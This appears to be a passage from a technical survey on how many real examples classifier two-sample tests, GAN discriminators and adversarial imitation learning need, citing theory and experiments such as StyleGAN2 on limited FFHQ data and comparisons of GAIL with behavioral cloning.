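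*Cross-fitting* wastes less data by swapping the roles of the two parts, so that every example serves once for training and once for testing. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proposes this to recover the power that splitting loses, and shows that it is valid if the training procedure is stable, which roughly means that changing one example barely changes the classifier. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) replaces accuracy with the classifier's estimated probabilities, so that a correct prediction counts for more when the classifier gives it a higher probability. It compares the result with what the same procedure produces on shuffled labels, without setting aside a test part. In its experiments with 100 examples from each of two 100-dimensional normal distributions, every accuracy test had less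 power than its probability-based counterpart. Shuffling labels is a good way to find out whether two distributions differ, but it helps less with finding out whether a particular critic works on new outputs, because that still requires new outputs.

Discriminators also have to work with scarce real examples, even though policy outputs are unlimited. *LOTTERY* (2026) points out that splitting a very small sample leaves both parts dominated by noise, and that enlarging the other sample can't fix this. If we test a discriminator by averaging its accuracy on real examples and its accuracy on policy outputs, each accuracy has its own sampling error, and having unlimited policy outputs removes only the second. If a test with equal numbers of each needs 310 real examples and 310 policy outputs, a test with unlimited policy outputs still needs about 155 real examples.

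### How the number grows with the problem

The classifier's accuracy, which we have taken as given so far, depends on the amount of training data and on how complicated the distributions are. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy, 2023) studies how many examples a test needs in the worst case over a class of distributions, when the same data have to train the classifier and test it.

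Let $S$ be the set of outputs that the classifier flags as coming from the policy. If it flags a fraction $P(S)$ of policy outputs and $Q(S)$ of real examples, its *separation* is

$$J = P(S) - Q(S).$$

This is Youden's index again, the quantity whose sign decided whether a pass/fail verifier helped or harmed. With equal numbers from each distribution, accuracy is $(1+J)/2$. Gerber and colleagues also measure the *size* of the flagged set by $\tau$, the smaller of $P(S)(1-P(S))$ and $Q(S)(1-Q(S))$. It is close to its maximum of $1/4$ when the classifier flags about half of everything, and close to zero when it flags almost nothing. Their Lemma 1 states that $n$ test examples from each distribution keep both kinds of error below $\delta$ if

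$$n \ge c\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{J}\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{J}\right)$$

for some constant $c$, where $\tau$ has to be an upper bound that holds whether or not the distributions differ. For a balanced classifier this grows as $1/J^2$, just as in the power formula. For a classifier that flags very little, it grows only as $1/J$.

An imbalanced classifier can therefore make a better test than a more accurate one. Suppose one classifier flags 50% of policy outputs and 40% of real examples, and another flags 5% of policy outputs and no real examples. The first, balanced classifier is 55% accurate, and the imbalanced one is 52.5% accurate. On 100 examples of each kind, the balanced classifier would typically flag 50 and 40, and the imbalanced one 5 and 0. If the distributions were the same, a lead as large as 50 to 40 would occur by chance about 8% of the time, while all five of the imbalanced classifier's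 flags would fall on policy outputs only about 3% of the time. Only the imbalanced classifier's result is significant at the 5% level. The tester has to compare the numbers of flags to see this, because an accuracy of 52.5% on 200 examples is consistent with random guessing.

The size of the flagged set matters most when there are many possible outputs and few examples. Suppose there are $k$ possible outcomes, and the *total variation distance* between the distributions, which is the largest separation any classifier could achieve, is $v$. A natural classifier counts how often each outcome appeared in each training sample, assigns the outcome to the distribution where it was more common, and tosses a coin for ties. With $n$ training examples from each distribution, and once $n$ is large enough for the test to work at all, Gerber and colleagues prove that its separation is at least about

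$$J \approx v^2 \min\left(\frac{n}{k},\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{k}},\ \frac{1}{v}\right).$$

The coin tosses make this classifier balanced, and the test needs $n \approx 1/J^2$. If there are more examples than outcomes, $J \approx v^2\sqrt{n/k}$, so $n \approx \sqrt{k}/v^2$. If there are more outcomes than examples, $J \approx v^2 n/k$, so $n \approx k^{2/3}/v^{4/3}$. The test needs the larger of these two numbers, and no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor if the distributions can be arbitrary.

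If no outcome is much more common than the average, $\sqrt{k}/v^2$ examples are enough even when $k$ is huge, but the balanced classifier can't achieve this. It guesses at random on every outcome it hasn't seen, which adds noise to the count without adding separation. Leaving those outcomes unflagged reduces $\tau$ to about $n/k$ while $J$ stays roughly the same size, and Lemma 1 then gives the smaller number of examples. Gerber and colleagues conclude that someone training a classifier for a test should aim for the test's power instead of the classifier's accuracy.

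Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern for normal distributions. For two distributions in $d$ dimensions with the same known covariance and means $g$ standard deviations apart, the power of the accuracy test with $n$ examples in total, split evenly, is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-z_{1-\alpha} + \frac{n g^2}{\sqrt{32\pi d}}\right).$$

The expression for the best possible test is the same without the $\pi$. The number of examples therefore grows as $\sqrt{d}/g^2$ for both tests, so the accuracy test has the optimal rate, but it needs $\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.77$ times as many examples. Splitting the data accounts for a factor of 1.41, and reducing each score to right or wrong accounts for the other 1.25. This constant doesn't affect the rate, but it matters to someone with 300 labels. Kim and colleagues recommend a purpose-built test when data are scarce and the likely difference is easy to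 specify. They recommend a classifier when the data are abundant or complex, like images, and nobody can say beforehand what the difference would be.

### Detecting a difference and learning it

All of these rates concern a single yes-or-no question about two whole distributions. A training signal has to do more, because the policy needs to know which outputs to produce more often and which less. Gerber (2025), in a doctoral thesis that includes the work on classifier tests, sets the two problems side by side. Learning a distribution over $k$ outcomes, to within a total variation distance of $v$, takes about $k/v^2$ examples. For $v = 0.1$, and leaving out constant factors, the numbers are:

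| Possible outcomes | Detect a difference, no outcome dominant | Detect a difference, any distributions | Learn the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 100,000,000 |

With 10,000 outcomes and 10,000 examples, each outcome appears about once in each sample, which is far too little to tell which outcomes the policy produces too often. A test can still detect that the distributions differ because it adds up weak evidence from thousands of outcomes, and the errors mostly cancel. These figures are for the worst case, where the outcomes are unrelated. Real texts and images have structure that a classifier can exploit, so it needs fewer examples for them, though I see no reason to expect the gap between detecting a difference and learning which outcomes differ to disappear.

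Gerber also analyzes the cases in between, where a classifier trains on $n$ examples from each of two distributions and then has to decide which one produced a batch of $m$ new outputs. If no outcome is dominant, the product $nm$ has to be at least about $k/v^4$, with $m$ at least $1/v^2$ and $n$ at least $\sqrt{k}/v^2$. For 10,000 outcomes and $v = 0.1$, the classifier needs about 10,000 training examples to judge a batch of 10,000 outputs. For a batch of 100, it needs about a million, as many as it would take to learn the distribution outright. A critic's task is harder still because it scores outputs one at a time. At $v = 0.1$, even a perfect discriminator could identify the source of a single output only 55% of the time.

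When the two normal distributions of Kim and colleagues have 10,000 dimensions and means one standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier is right 69% of the time. By their formula, about 2,500 examples in total are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. The classifier that does this is trained on half of those examples and is right only 53.5% of the time. It would need about 58,000 training examples to reach 65%.

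Suppose we use the 53.5% classifier as a critic. Its score measures how far an output lies along a learned direction. Tilting the policy toward high scores with strength $b$ moves the policy's mean a distance $b$ in that direction, at a KL divergence of $b^2/2$. The learned direction is mostly noise, and its cosine with the true direction is only 0.17. The policy comes closest to the real distribution at $b = 0.17$, where it has closed 1.5% of the gap. It returns to its original distance at $b = 0.35$, after only 0.06 nats of KL divergence. At $b = 1$, where a move in the true direction would have closed the gap entirely, it is 29% farther away than when it started. With a critic trained on 58,000 examples, the cosine is 0.77 and the policy can close 36% of the gap. It then returns to its original distance at $b = 1.54$.

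Retraining the critic on fresh policy outputs as the policy changes would not make the smaller dataset sufficient. The average of its roughly 625 real training examples lies about four standard deviations from the true mean, so a policy that matched that average perfectly would end up four times as far from the true mean as it began.

Passing a two-sample test is thus weak evidence that a critic is useful. A classifier that beats chance only slightly will almost certainly pass if there are enough test examples. Kim and colleagues describe a limit in which the accuracy of every classifier, including the best possible one, approaches 50%, but the test retains real power. The measured accuracy is more informative than whether the test passes. A critic that scores 51% on 100,000 held-out examples has certainly learned something, but probably not enough to optimize against for long.

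Failing the test is also weak evidence. With only 100 held-out comparisons, a reward model whose true accuracy is 55% fails about three times out of four. A classifier can also fail because of how it uses its training data, even when the distributions are far apart. Here is a numerical version of an example from Gerber and colleagues. The policy produces 1,000 outcomes equally often. Half of the real examples are spread evenly over the same 1,000 outcomes, and the other half over 2,000 outcomes that the policy never produces. The best possible discriminator would be right 75% of the time. Suppose a discriminator is trained on 100 examples of each kind and accepts as real only the outcomes that appeared more often among the real examples than among the policy's. On new data it accepts about 3.5% of real examples and 4.4% of policy outputs, which is worse than chance. This happens because about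 half of the outcomes it accepts are ones that the policy produces twice as often as they occur in the real distribution.

The opposite rule, which rejects only outcomes that appeared more often among the policy's outputs than among the real ones, works on the same 200 examples. It rejects about 9% of new policy outputs and 4.5% of new real ones. Gerber and colleagues prove that at least one of the two rules always rejects policy outputs at a higher rate than real ones on average, and they use held-out examples to choose between the rules.

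## What does a discriminator teach a generator when data run short?

The example with two normal distributions showed that a discriminator with few real examples can push a policy in a largely wrong direction. That discriminator was linear and stayed fixed, whereas most discriminators in use are neural networks that keep training while the policy changes. Researchers have studied these most closely in *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. GANs were the leading image generators until diffusion models overtook them in the early 2020s. Researchers have since used discriminators to make diffusion models faster.

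The policy in a GAN is a *generator*, a network $G$ that turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and the next adjusts the generator so that its images get higher outputs from the discriminator. The objective is

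$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The generator learns only from the gradient of $D$ and never receives a real image. The gradient gives the change to each pixel that would raise the discriminator's output fastest. For a 256 × 256 color image, it has 196,608 components, whereas a reward model in best-of-N supplies one number per output.

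For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{real}}(x)/(p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x))$. Once the real and generated distributions match, it outputs 1/2 everywhere, its gradient is zero, and the generator stops changing. A discriminator trained on a finite set of images does not necessarily behave this way.

### What the theory guarantees

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, measured the gap between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ by the largest difference in average output that any discriminator in a class $\mathcal{F}$ can achieve:

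$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[D]\big|.$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contained every function with values between 0 and 1, this would be the total variation distance. When $\mathcal{F}$ contains only neural networks of a given design with $p$ parameters, they call it the *neural net distance*. They proved that the distance between two samples is within $\epsilon$ of the distance between the distributions, with high probability, if each sample contains at least

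$$m \ge c\,\frac{p \log(Lp/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples, where $c$ is a constant and $L$ limits how fast the output changes with the weights. The proof counts discriminators. The logarithm of the number of noticeably different networks with $p$ parameters is about $p\log(Lp/\epsilon)$, and the probability that a sample misrepresents any one of them by more than $\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially in $m\epsilon^2$. Enough examples therefore rule out a misleading result for all the networks at once. The guarantee also holds at every step of a training run that reuses the same real images, unless the run is exponentially long.

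This bound guarantees little when data are scarce. For a discriminator with 20 million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it requires more than two billion images, even without the constant and the logarithm. Smaller datasets may be enough in practice, since the bound covers the worst case, but it doesn't show that they are.

A small neural net distance also doesn't mean that the generator has learned the distribution. Suppose a generator has memorized $m$ real images and returns one of them at random. Its output distribution is the empirical distribution of a sample of size $m$, so by the same theorem no discriminator in the class can separate it from the real distribution by more than $\epsilon$. More real images don't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's number of parameters.

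Very powerful discriminators have the opposite problem. Arora and colleagues showed that an unrestricted discriminator can perfectly separate a high-dimensional normal distribution from a sample drawn from it, as long as the sample size grows no faster than polynomially with the dimension. On a finite training set, a generator that has learned the distribution exactly can therefore get the worst possible score, while one that has memorized the training images gets a perfect score.

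Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, made this tension explicit. Let $\nu_m$ be the generator's distribution after training on $m$ real examples, and let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest distance from the real distribution that any setting of the generator could reach. They proved that the trained generator's excess over this minimum satisfies

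$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu_m) - d_{\min} \le \epsilon + 2R_m(\mathcal{F}) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{8\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

except with a probability of at most $\delta$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error left by imperfect optimization, and $\Delta$ is the largest output of any discriminator. $R_m(\mathcal{F})$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on $m$ examples. A smaller class of discriminators has a lower complexity and needs fewer examples, however large the generator is. But it also makes $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ a weaker measure, so a small value means less.

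In the simplest case, a discriminator with a single neuron can in principle distinguish any two different distributions. The generator's excess error, as measured by this discriminator, falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ training examples, so four times the data halves it. If we instead measure the error with all bounded functions that change at a limited rate, the bound falls only as $m^{-1/(d+3)}$ in $d$ dimensions. In 97 dimensions, halving it would take $2^{100}$ times as much data. For KL divergence, the guarantee requires the densities to satisfy conditions that image data rarely meet. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why some GANs assign lower probability to held-out images as their training loss improves.

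*Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) proved that comparing the samples directly, as GANs already do, estimates the neural net distance at the best possible rate, so a better way of comparing them wouldn't solve the problem.

### Why stopping early can help

These bounds describe the end of training. *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (Yang and E, 2021) analyzes the whole course of training in a simplified model. The model replaces the generator with a probability density that can take any shape. Its discriminator has fixed random neurons, and training adjusts only their output weights. The density rises where the discriminator's output is high and falls where it is low.

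They measured error by the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, roughly the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. After training for time $t$ on $n$ examples in the $d$-dimensional unit cube, the error is at most

$$W_2 \le \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt{t}} + \frac{B\,t}{\sqrt{n}}\right), \qquad B = 4\sqrt{2\log 2d} + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)},$$

with probability $1-\delta$. $A$ measures how far the initial density is from the true one, in a norm suited to the discriminator. The first term shrinks as the model learns. The second grows as it absorbs the peculiarities of the sample. Stopping at a time proportional to $n^{1/3}$ balances them and leaves an error proportional to $n^{-1/6}$, apart from factors that depend on the dimension. Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data, whereas without assumptions about the distribution it can take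 about $2^d$ times as much. If training continues indefinitely, the density converges to the training sample.

Yang and E therefore see an advantage in the weakness that Arora and colleagues found. A discriminator that can barely distinguish a sample from its source is also slow to push the model toward memorizing that sample. The guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/8}$ when the discriminator and the density learn at similar speeds, which is slower than when the discriminator is fully trained at every moment.

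The bound explains the pattern better than it predicts actual errors. For 70,000 color images of 256 × 256 pixels, even with $A = 1$ and 95% confidence, its lowest value is 84% of the largest distance possible in the cube. The best stopping time depends on $A$, which nobody knows in advance. The model also has no generator network. Adding one generally makes the optimization problem nonconvex, and Yang and E offer only a heuristic argument that the sampling error would still grow as $t/\sqrt{n}$.

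### What happens with fewer faces

Experiments with real GANs show the same rise and fall in quality. For *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, then a leading GAN, on random subsets of FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 face photographs. They added a mirror image of each photograph, so their largest training set had 140,000 images.

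Karras and colleagues measured quality with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), where lower is better. To compute it, one passes real and generated images through a trained image classifier, fits a normal distribution to each set of internal features, and calculates the distance between the two distributions. Their comparisons always used 50,000 generated images and all the available real ones, even when the GAN had trained on only a subset.

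In every run, FID fell at first and then began to rise, earlier for smaller subsets. The discriminator's outputs for real and generated images initially overlapped, but they drifted apart as it became more confident, and FID began to rise at about the point where they no longer overlapped enough. Meanwhile, the discriminator was learning to recognize its own training images instead of real faces in general. Its accuracy on a separate validation set of real faces dropped, and its outputs for those faces increasingly resembled its outputs for generated images.

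Unlike a fixed reward model, the discriminator keeps training, so its outputs for generated images can fall while the images get worse. The final images may be worse than those from an earlier stage of training, but they are usually still better than the first ones, because a generator trained from scratch starts by producing noise.

Break-even is a more realistic concern when the generator has already learned from another dataset. Karras and colleagues found that, with small target datasets, such generators quickly reached a reasonable FID, but it then worsened as training continued. Starting from a trained model still helped a great deal. For MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from artworks, they used the kernel inception distance, which is similar to FID but unbiased for small samples. Multiplied by 1,000, it was 35.7 for a GAN trained from scratch and 3.2 for one that started from a model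 of photographed faces.

### How the feedback goes wrong

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, trace the problem to the requirement that the discriminator label every generated image as fake, including any that are as good as real ones. If images vary continuously, a finite set of generated images will almost surely share no image with the training set, even when the two distributions are identical. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can therefore separate the two sets perfectly, and its outputs on them don't measure how close the generator is to matching the real distribution.

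Such a discriminator also gives its steepest gradients near the training images. Suppose its output for a real image $x$ is always at least $\epsilon$ higher than for a generated image $y$. Its average slope on the line between them is then at least

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert x - y \rVert},$$

which grows without limit as $y$ approaches $x$. A single close pair can dominate a training step. For instance, take a batch of 64 generated images with an output gap of 0.2 for each, and assume that the slope is even along each line. If 63 of them are at a distance of 10 from a real image and one is at a distance of 0.01, that one image accounts for about 94% of the total size of the gradients. Since all the images come from the same generator weights, the update can pull many of them toward one training photograph. Thanh-Tung and colleagues regard this as a cause of *mode collapse*, where a generator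 produces only a few kinds of image.

Karras and colleagues also observed that the gradients became very simple as training went on without augmentation, because the discriminator relied on only a handful of features. The generator could then score well on those features while the rest of the image stopped making sense.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues proposed a penalty on the squared size of the discriminator's gradient at points between generated and real images. The ideal discriminator becomes flat as the generated and real distributions get closer, and the penalty pushes the trained discriminator to be flatter too. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the penalty reduced mode collapse and made training less sensitive to its settings.

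### Measuring overfitting and correcting it

Karras and colleagues turned their observations into two measures of overfitting. Both use the discriminator's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, so that zero corresponds to a probability of one half. If $\bar{D}_{\text{train}}$, $\bar{D}_{\text{val}}$ and $\bar{D}_{\text{gen}}$ are the average outputs for training, validation and generated images, the first measure is the validation ratio

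$$r_v = \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{train}} - \bar{D}_{\text{val}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{train}} - \bar{D}_{\text{gen}}}.$$

The ratio $r_v$ shows where the discriminator's average output for validation images, which are real images it wasn't trained on, falls between its averages for training images and generated images. It is 0 when the average for validation images is the same as for training images, and 1 when it is the same as for generated images. If the averages are 2 for training images, 0.5 for validation images and −1 for generated images, $r_v$ is 0.5.

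The sign-based measure $r_t$ needs no validation set, so every real image can be used for training. It is the share of training images with positive discriminator outputs minus the share with negative outputs, averaged over four batches, or 256 images. Karras and colleagues aimed for 0.6, which corresponds to positive outputs for 80% of training images. A high $r_t$ can mean either that the discriminator is overfitting or that it generalizes well and the generator is still poor, and only $r_v$ distinguishes the two cases.

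They used $r_t$ to control *adaptive discriminator augmentation*. The system may flip, rotate, shift, stretch or recolor each image, real or generated, before it reaches the discriminator, applying each change with probability $p$. The discriminator therefore rarely receives the same picture twice, which makes memorization harder. Every four batches, the system raises $p$ slightly if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it if $r_t$ is below.

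The generator can avoid producing rotated and recolored faces if the augmentations leave enough information to recover the original distribution. If the system turned every image by a random multiple of 90 degrees, upright and sideways faces would be equally common, and the training signal wouldn't favor the correct orientation. If it leaves some images alone, upright faces remain the most common, and only a generator that produces upright faces can match that distribution. In practice, augmentations were unlikely to leak into the generated images as long as $p$ stayed below about 0.8.

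Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, reported the following FIDs for GANs trained on subsets of FFHQ:

| Real faces | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.2 | 19.6 |
| 2,000 | 42.6 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | 16.1 | 8.4 |

Training on 2,000 faces with augmentation worked as well as training on 10,000 without it. Both results come from the best snapshot of each training run, so they already include the benefit of stopping early. Early stopping alone evidently fails to prevent much of the harm caused by limited data.

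In tests with fixed values of $p$, strong augmentation gave the best results with 2,000 images but was less useful with 10,000. With 140,000 images, every type of augmentation made FID worse. Strong augmentation also slowed training. With 2,000 images, the adaptive rule eventually applied augmentations almost all the time, which was beyond the safe limit, and FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5.

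Low FIDs on very small datasets call for some caution, because at that scale FID can't distinguish a generator that has learned to make new faces from one that copies its training images. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that only returns random training images. With 1,000 faces, their augmented GAN only matched that FID.

### Smaller discriminators

The trade-off that Zhang and colleagues described suggests another remedy, which is to use a smaller discriminator. Karras and colleagues tried this and found that it generally made results worse without preventing overfitting. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving GANs with A Dynamic Discriminator*, got a different result, especially when they changed the discriminator's size during training. These are their FIDs for StyleGAN2 on FFHQ without adaptive augmentation:

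| Width of the discriminator's layers | 100 images | 2,000 images | 140,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 179.2 | 78.8 | 3.75 |
| Half | 137.3 | 63.4 | 4.73 |
| Growing from half to full | 181.0 | 63.2 | 3.53 |
| Shrinking from full to half | 50.4 | 23.5 | 3.74 |

With few images, shrinking the discriminator during training helped far more than starting with a small one. This is consistent with the discriminator overfitting late in training. But the shrinking method also picks a random subset of the network's filters at each step, so the generator faces a slightly different discriminator every time. Some of the gain may come from this variation rather than the smaller size. The results aren't directly comparable with those of Kumari and colleagues, who reported an FID of 42.6 for plain StyleGAN2 with 2,000 faces, compared with 78.8 here.

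### Starting from pretrained features

A discriminator trained from scratch has to learn what eyes, fur and shadows look like from only a few images, and generalize from those same images. Kumari and colleagues instead used vision networks already trained on large image collections. They froze these networks and trained only a small classifier on top of each, so the few real images had to determine far fewer parameters.

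They chose among eight networks by training a linear classifier on each network's features to separate real from generated images, then picking the network with the lowest error on held-out images. This is a classifier two-sample test used for a new purpose. In trials with 1,000 images, networks with lower error generally produced better generators.

When trained on 1,000 faces, a discriminator based on pretrained features classified unseen real images more accurately than the usual discriminator, which overfitted despite adaptive augmentation. Adding three pretrained discriminators to an augmented GAN reduced FID from 19.6 to 10.6 with 1,000 faces, from 16.1 to 8.2 with 2,000, and from 8.4 to 5.9 with 10,000. On cat photographs, a GAN with pretrained discriminators matched plain StyleGAN2 using 10,000 training images instead of 1.6 million.

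Kumari and colleagues still needed the original discriminator, because training diverged when they used only the pretrained ones. Fully retraining a strong pretrained network also didn't work well, because the network overfitted and became too strong for the generator.

Some of the improvement in FID may also be an artifact. FID uses features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A discriminator whose features come from similar training can push the generator toward whatever that classifier measures. Yang and colleagues cite later work that raised this concern. Kumari and colleagues partly anticipated it by leaving FID's own classifier out of their set and also reporting other measures.

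### Discriminators in few-step generators

By 2025 and 2026, pretrained discriminators had become common in another kind of image generator, the diffusion model. These models generate images slowly, by removing noise over many steps. *Distillation* trains a student model to produce similar images in one or a few steps, and a discriminator can help restore the detail lost by taking fewer steps. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes the common discriminator design as a frozen copy of the original diffusion model with small trainable classifiers on top. *Flash-DMD* (2025) instead freezes the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network for outlining objects. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) uses two discriminators, one starting from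 the diffusion model and the other from SAM's encoder.

Better features haven't eliminated memorization. Many of these systems add noise to both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) explains that a discriminator can separate distributions that don't overlap without giving the generator a useful signal, and that noise makes them overlap. According to *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026), with very little noise the discriminator overfits to trivial artifacts or memorizes particular real images, and the generator collapses onto a few kinds of output. With too much noise, too little structure remains for the discriminator to judge. The paper's best FID, 2.31, came from moderately low noise, compared with 9.98 when training used only the higher noise levels. Much like augmentation, noise makes memorization harder but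 also hides real differences.

A trained discriminator may not always be necessary. *FisherDistill* (Bhosale, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula that uses the means and covariances of two groups to find the direction that best separates them. This removes the discriminator's training loop and the risk of training it for too long, although the means and covariances must still be estimated from data. The replacement improved image quality across several distillation methods and closed much of the gap to versions with a trained discriminator.

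Distillation can also avoid the shortage of real examples. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation* trains its discriminator on images from an eight-step teacher model instead of photographs. The teacher can generate as many images as needed, but the discriminator then rewards the generator for matching the teacher's output, including its mistakes.

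## With few demonstrations, is a learned discriminator better than plain imitation?

A GAN's generator never receives a real image, so it depends entirely on the discriminator. But when the examples are demonstrations of a task, a policy can copy them directly, without a critic, through *behavioral cloning*. This supervised method makes the expert's actions as probable as possible under the policy by maximizing the sum of $\log \pi(a|s)$ over the demonstrations, where $a$ is the expert's action in recorded state $s$. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on good answers is the same method, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

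A discriminator is worth training only if it produces a better policy than plain imitation does from the same demonstrations. Its advantage is clearest on long tasks where a single mistake causes failure and the policy can learn by trial and error. For text, training with a discriminator generally gave worse results than plain imitation until developers began building discriminators from pretrained language models.

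The best-known form of *adversarial imitation* is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. The policy acts in an environment, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the expert's. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The two steps alternate, as in a GAN. The environment doesn't have to supply a reward, but the policy must be able to act in it during training.

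### How many demonstrations each method needs

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare the two requirements. Suppose the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and we want a policy whose average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, cloning needs about

$$N \approx \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon}$$

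demonstrations, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. To see why, take a deterministic policy that departs from the expert in more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes. It agrees with all $N$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N \le e^{-\epsilon N}$. The chance that any such policy survives is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-\epsilon N}$, which becomes small once $N$ is somewhat larger than $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon$.

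The adversarial method that Li and colleagues propose learns a model of the environment through practice and uses the demonstrations only to learn a reward. It needs about

$$N \approx \frac{\sigma^2\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\epsilon}$$

demonstrations, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rewards and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any of them. The demonstrations have to establish the expert's average reward under every candidate. An average over $N$ episodes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, hence the $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$, and the logarithm is the cost of getting all the candidates right at once.

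Ignoring constants, the adversarial method needs fewer demonstrations when

$$\log|\mathcal{R}| < \frac{\log|\Pi|}{1+\sigma^2/\epsilon}.$$

The table gives the error that each formula allows for invented class sizes, with $\log|\Pi| = 1{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and unlimited practice.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Adversarial, $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert = 10$ | Adversarial, $\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert = 1{,}000$ |
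|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No guarantee | 0.22 | No guarantee |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.016 |

The adversarial method has the advantage when data are scarce and the designer already knows a lot about the reward. With only one candidate reward, it needs no demonstrations, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. But a small class of candidates helps only if it includes the true reward, as the guarantee assumes. A neural-network discriminator as large as the policy is closer to the last column, where cloning has the better guarantee.

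Randomness in the environment also favors cloning. A cloned policy only has to match the expert's actions, whereas an adversarial one has to match how often the expert reaches each state, which depends partly on chance. If the expert's actions are also random, cloning needs about $\sigma^2\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, and which method needs fewer depends on the sizes of the policy class $\Pi$ and the discriminator class.

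Li and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each. On Humanoid, the most complex, cloning reached 6% of the expert's reward, GAIL 27% and the new method 99%. The gaps were smaller on the two simpler robots. Cloning reached 79% on one, GAIL 89% and the new method 96%. On the other, cloning reached 58%, GAIL 81% and the new method 90%. Neural-network rewards don't form a small class, so a small reward class probably doesn't explain these gains.

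### Errors that compound

Cloning gives a policy no guidance in states that the demonstrations don't cover. If a cloned robot has a small probability $p$ of a fatal mistake at each of $H$ steps, and loses one unit of reward for every step after it, the expected loss is about $pH^2/2$. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a bound that is also quadratic in $H$. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $N$ demonstrations, a cloned policy falls short of the expert by up to about $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, and never by more than the total available reward, $H$. This is consistent with the formula for cloning above, because a class of policies with a separate rule for each state and step has a $\log|\Pi|$ proportional to $H|\mathcal{S}|$, and the total reward adds another factor of $H$.

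Xu and colleagues studied an adversarial method that minimizes the total variation distance between the policy's and the demonstrations' frequencies of states and actions, summed over all steps. On a certain class of tasks, they proved that its shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\min\left\{1, \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/N}\right\},$$

however long the task is.

Their smallest example shows how this is possible. It has two good states, A and B, and a trap, and each two-step episode starts in A or B with equal probability. In either good state, the expert's action earns 1 and leads to A or B at random, while the wrong action earns nothing and leads to the trap. Suppose there are two demonstrations that both start in A, and one stays there while the other moves to B. A cloned policy has no data for B at the first step, so it acts at random there, enters the trap in a quarter of episodes, and earns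 0.5 less than the expert on average.

Now let $\beta$ be the probability that the adversarial policy takes the expert's action in B at the first step. The mismatch with the demonstrations at that step is the same for every $\beta$. But at the second step the policy is in the trap with probability $(1-\beta)/2$, and the expert never goes there. The total mismatch is $2-\beta$, which is smallest at $\beta = 1$. The policy therefore learns the right action in B, even though no demonstration covered it, because the wrong action increases the mismatch at the second step.

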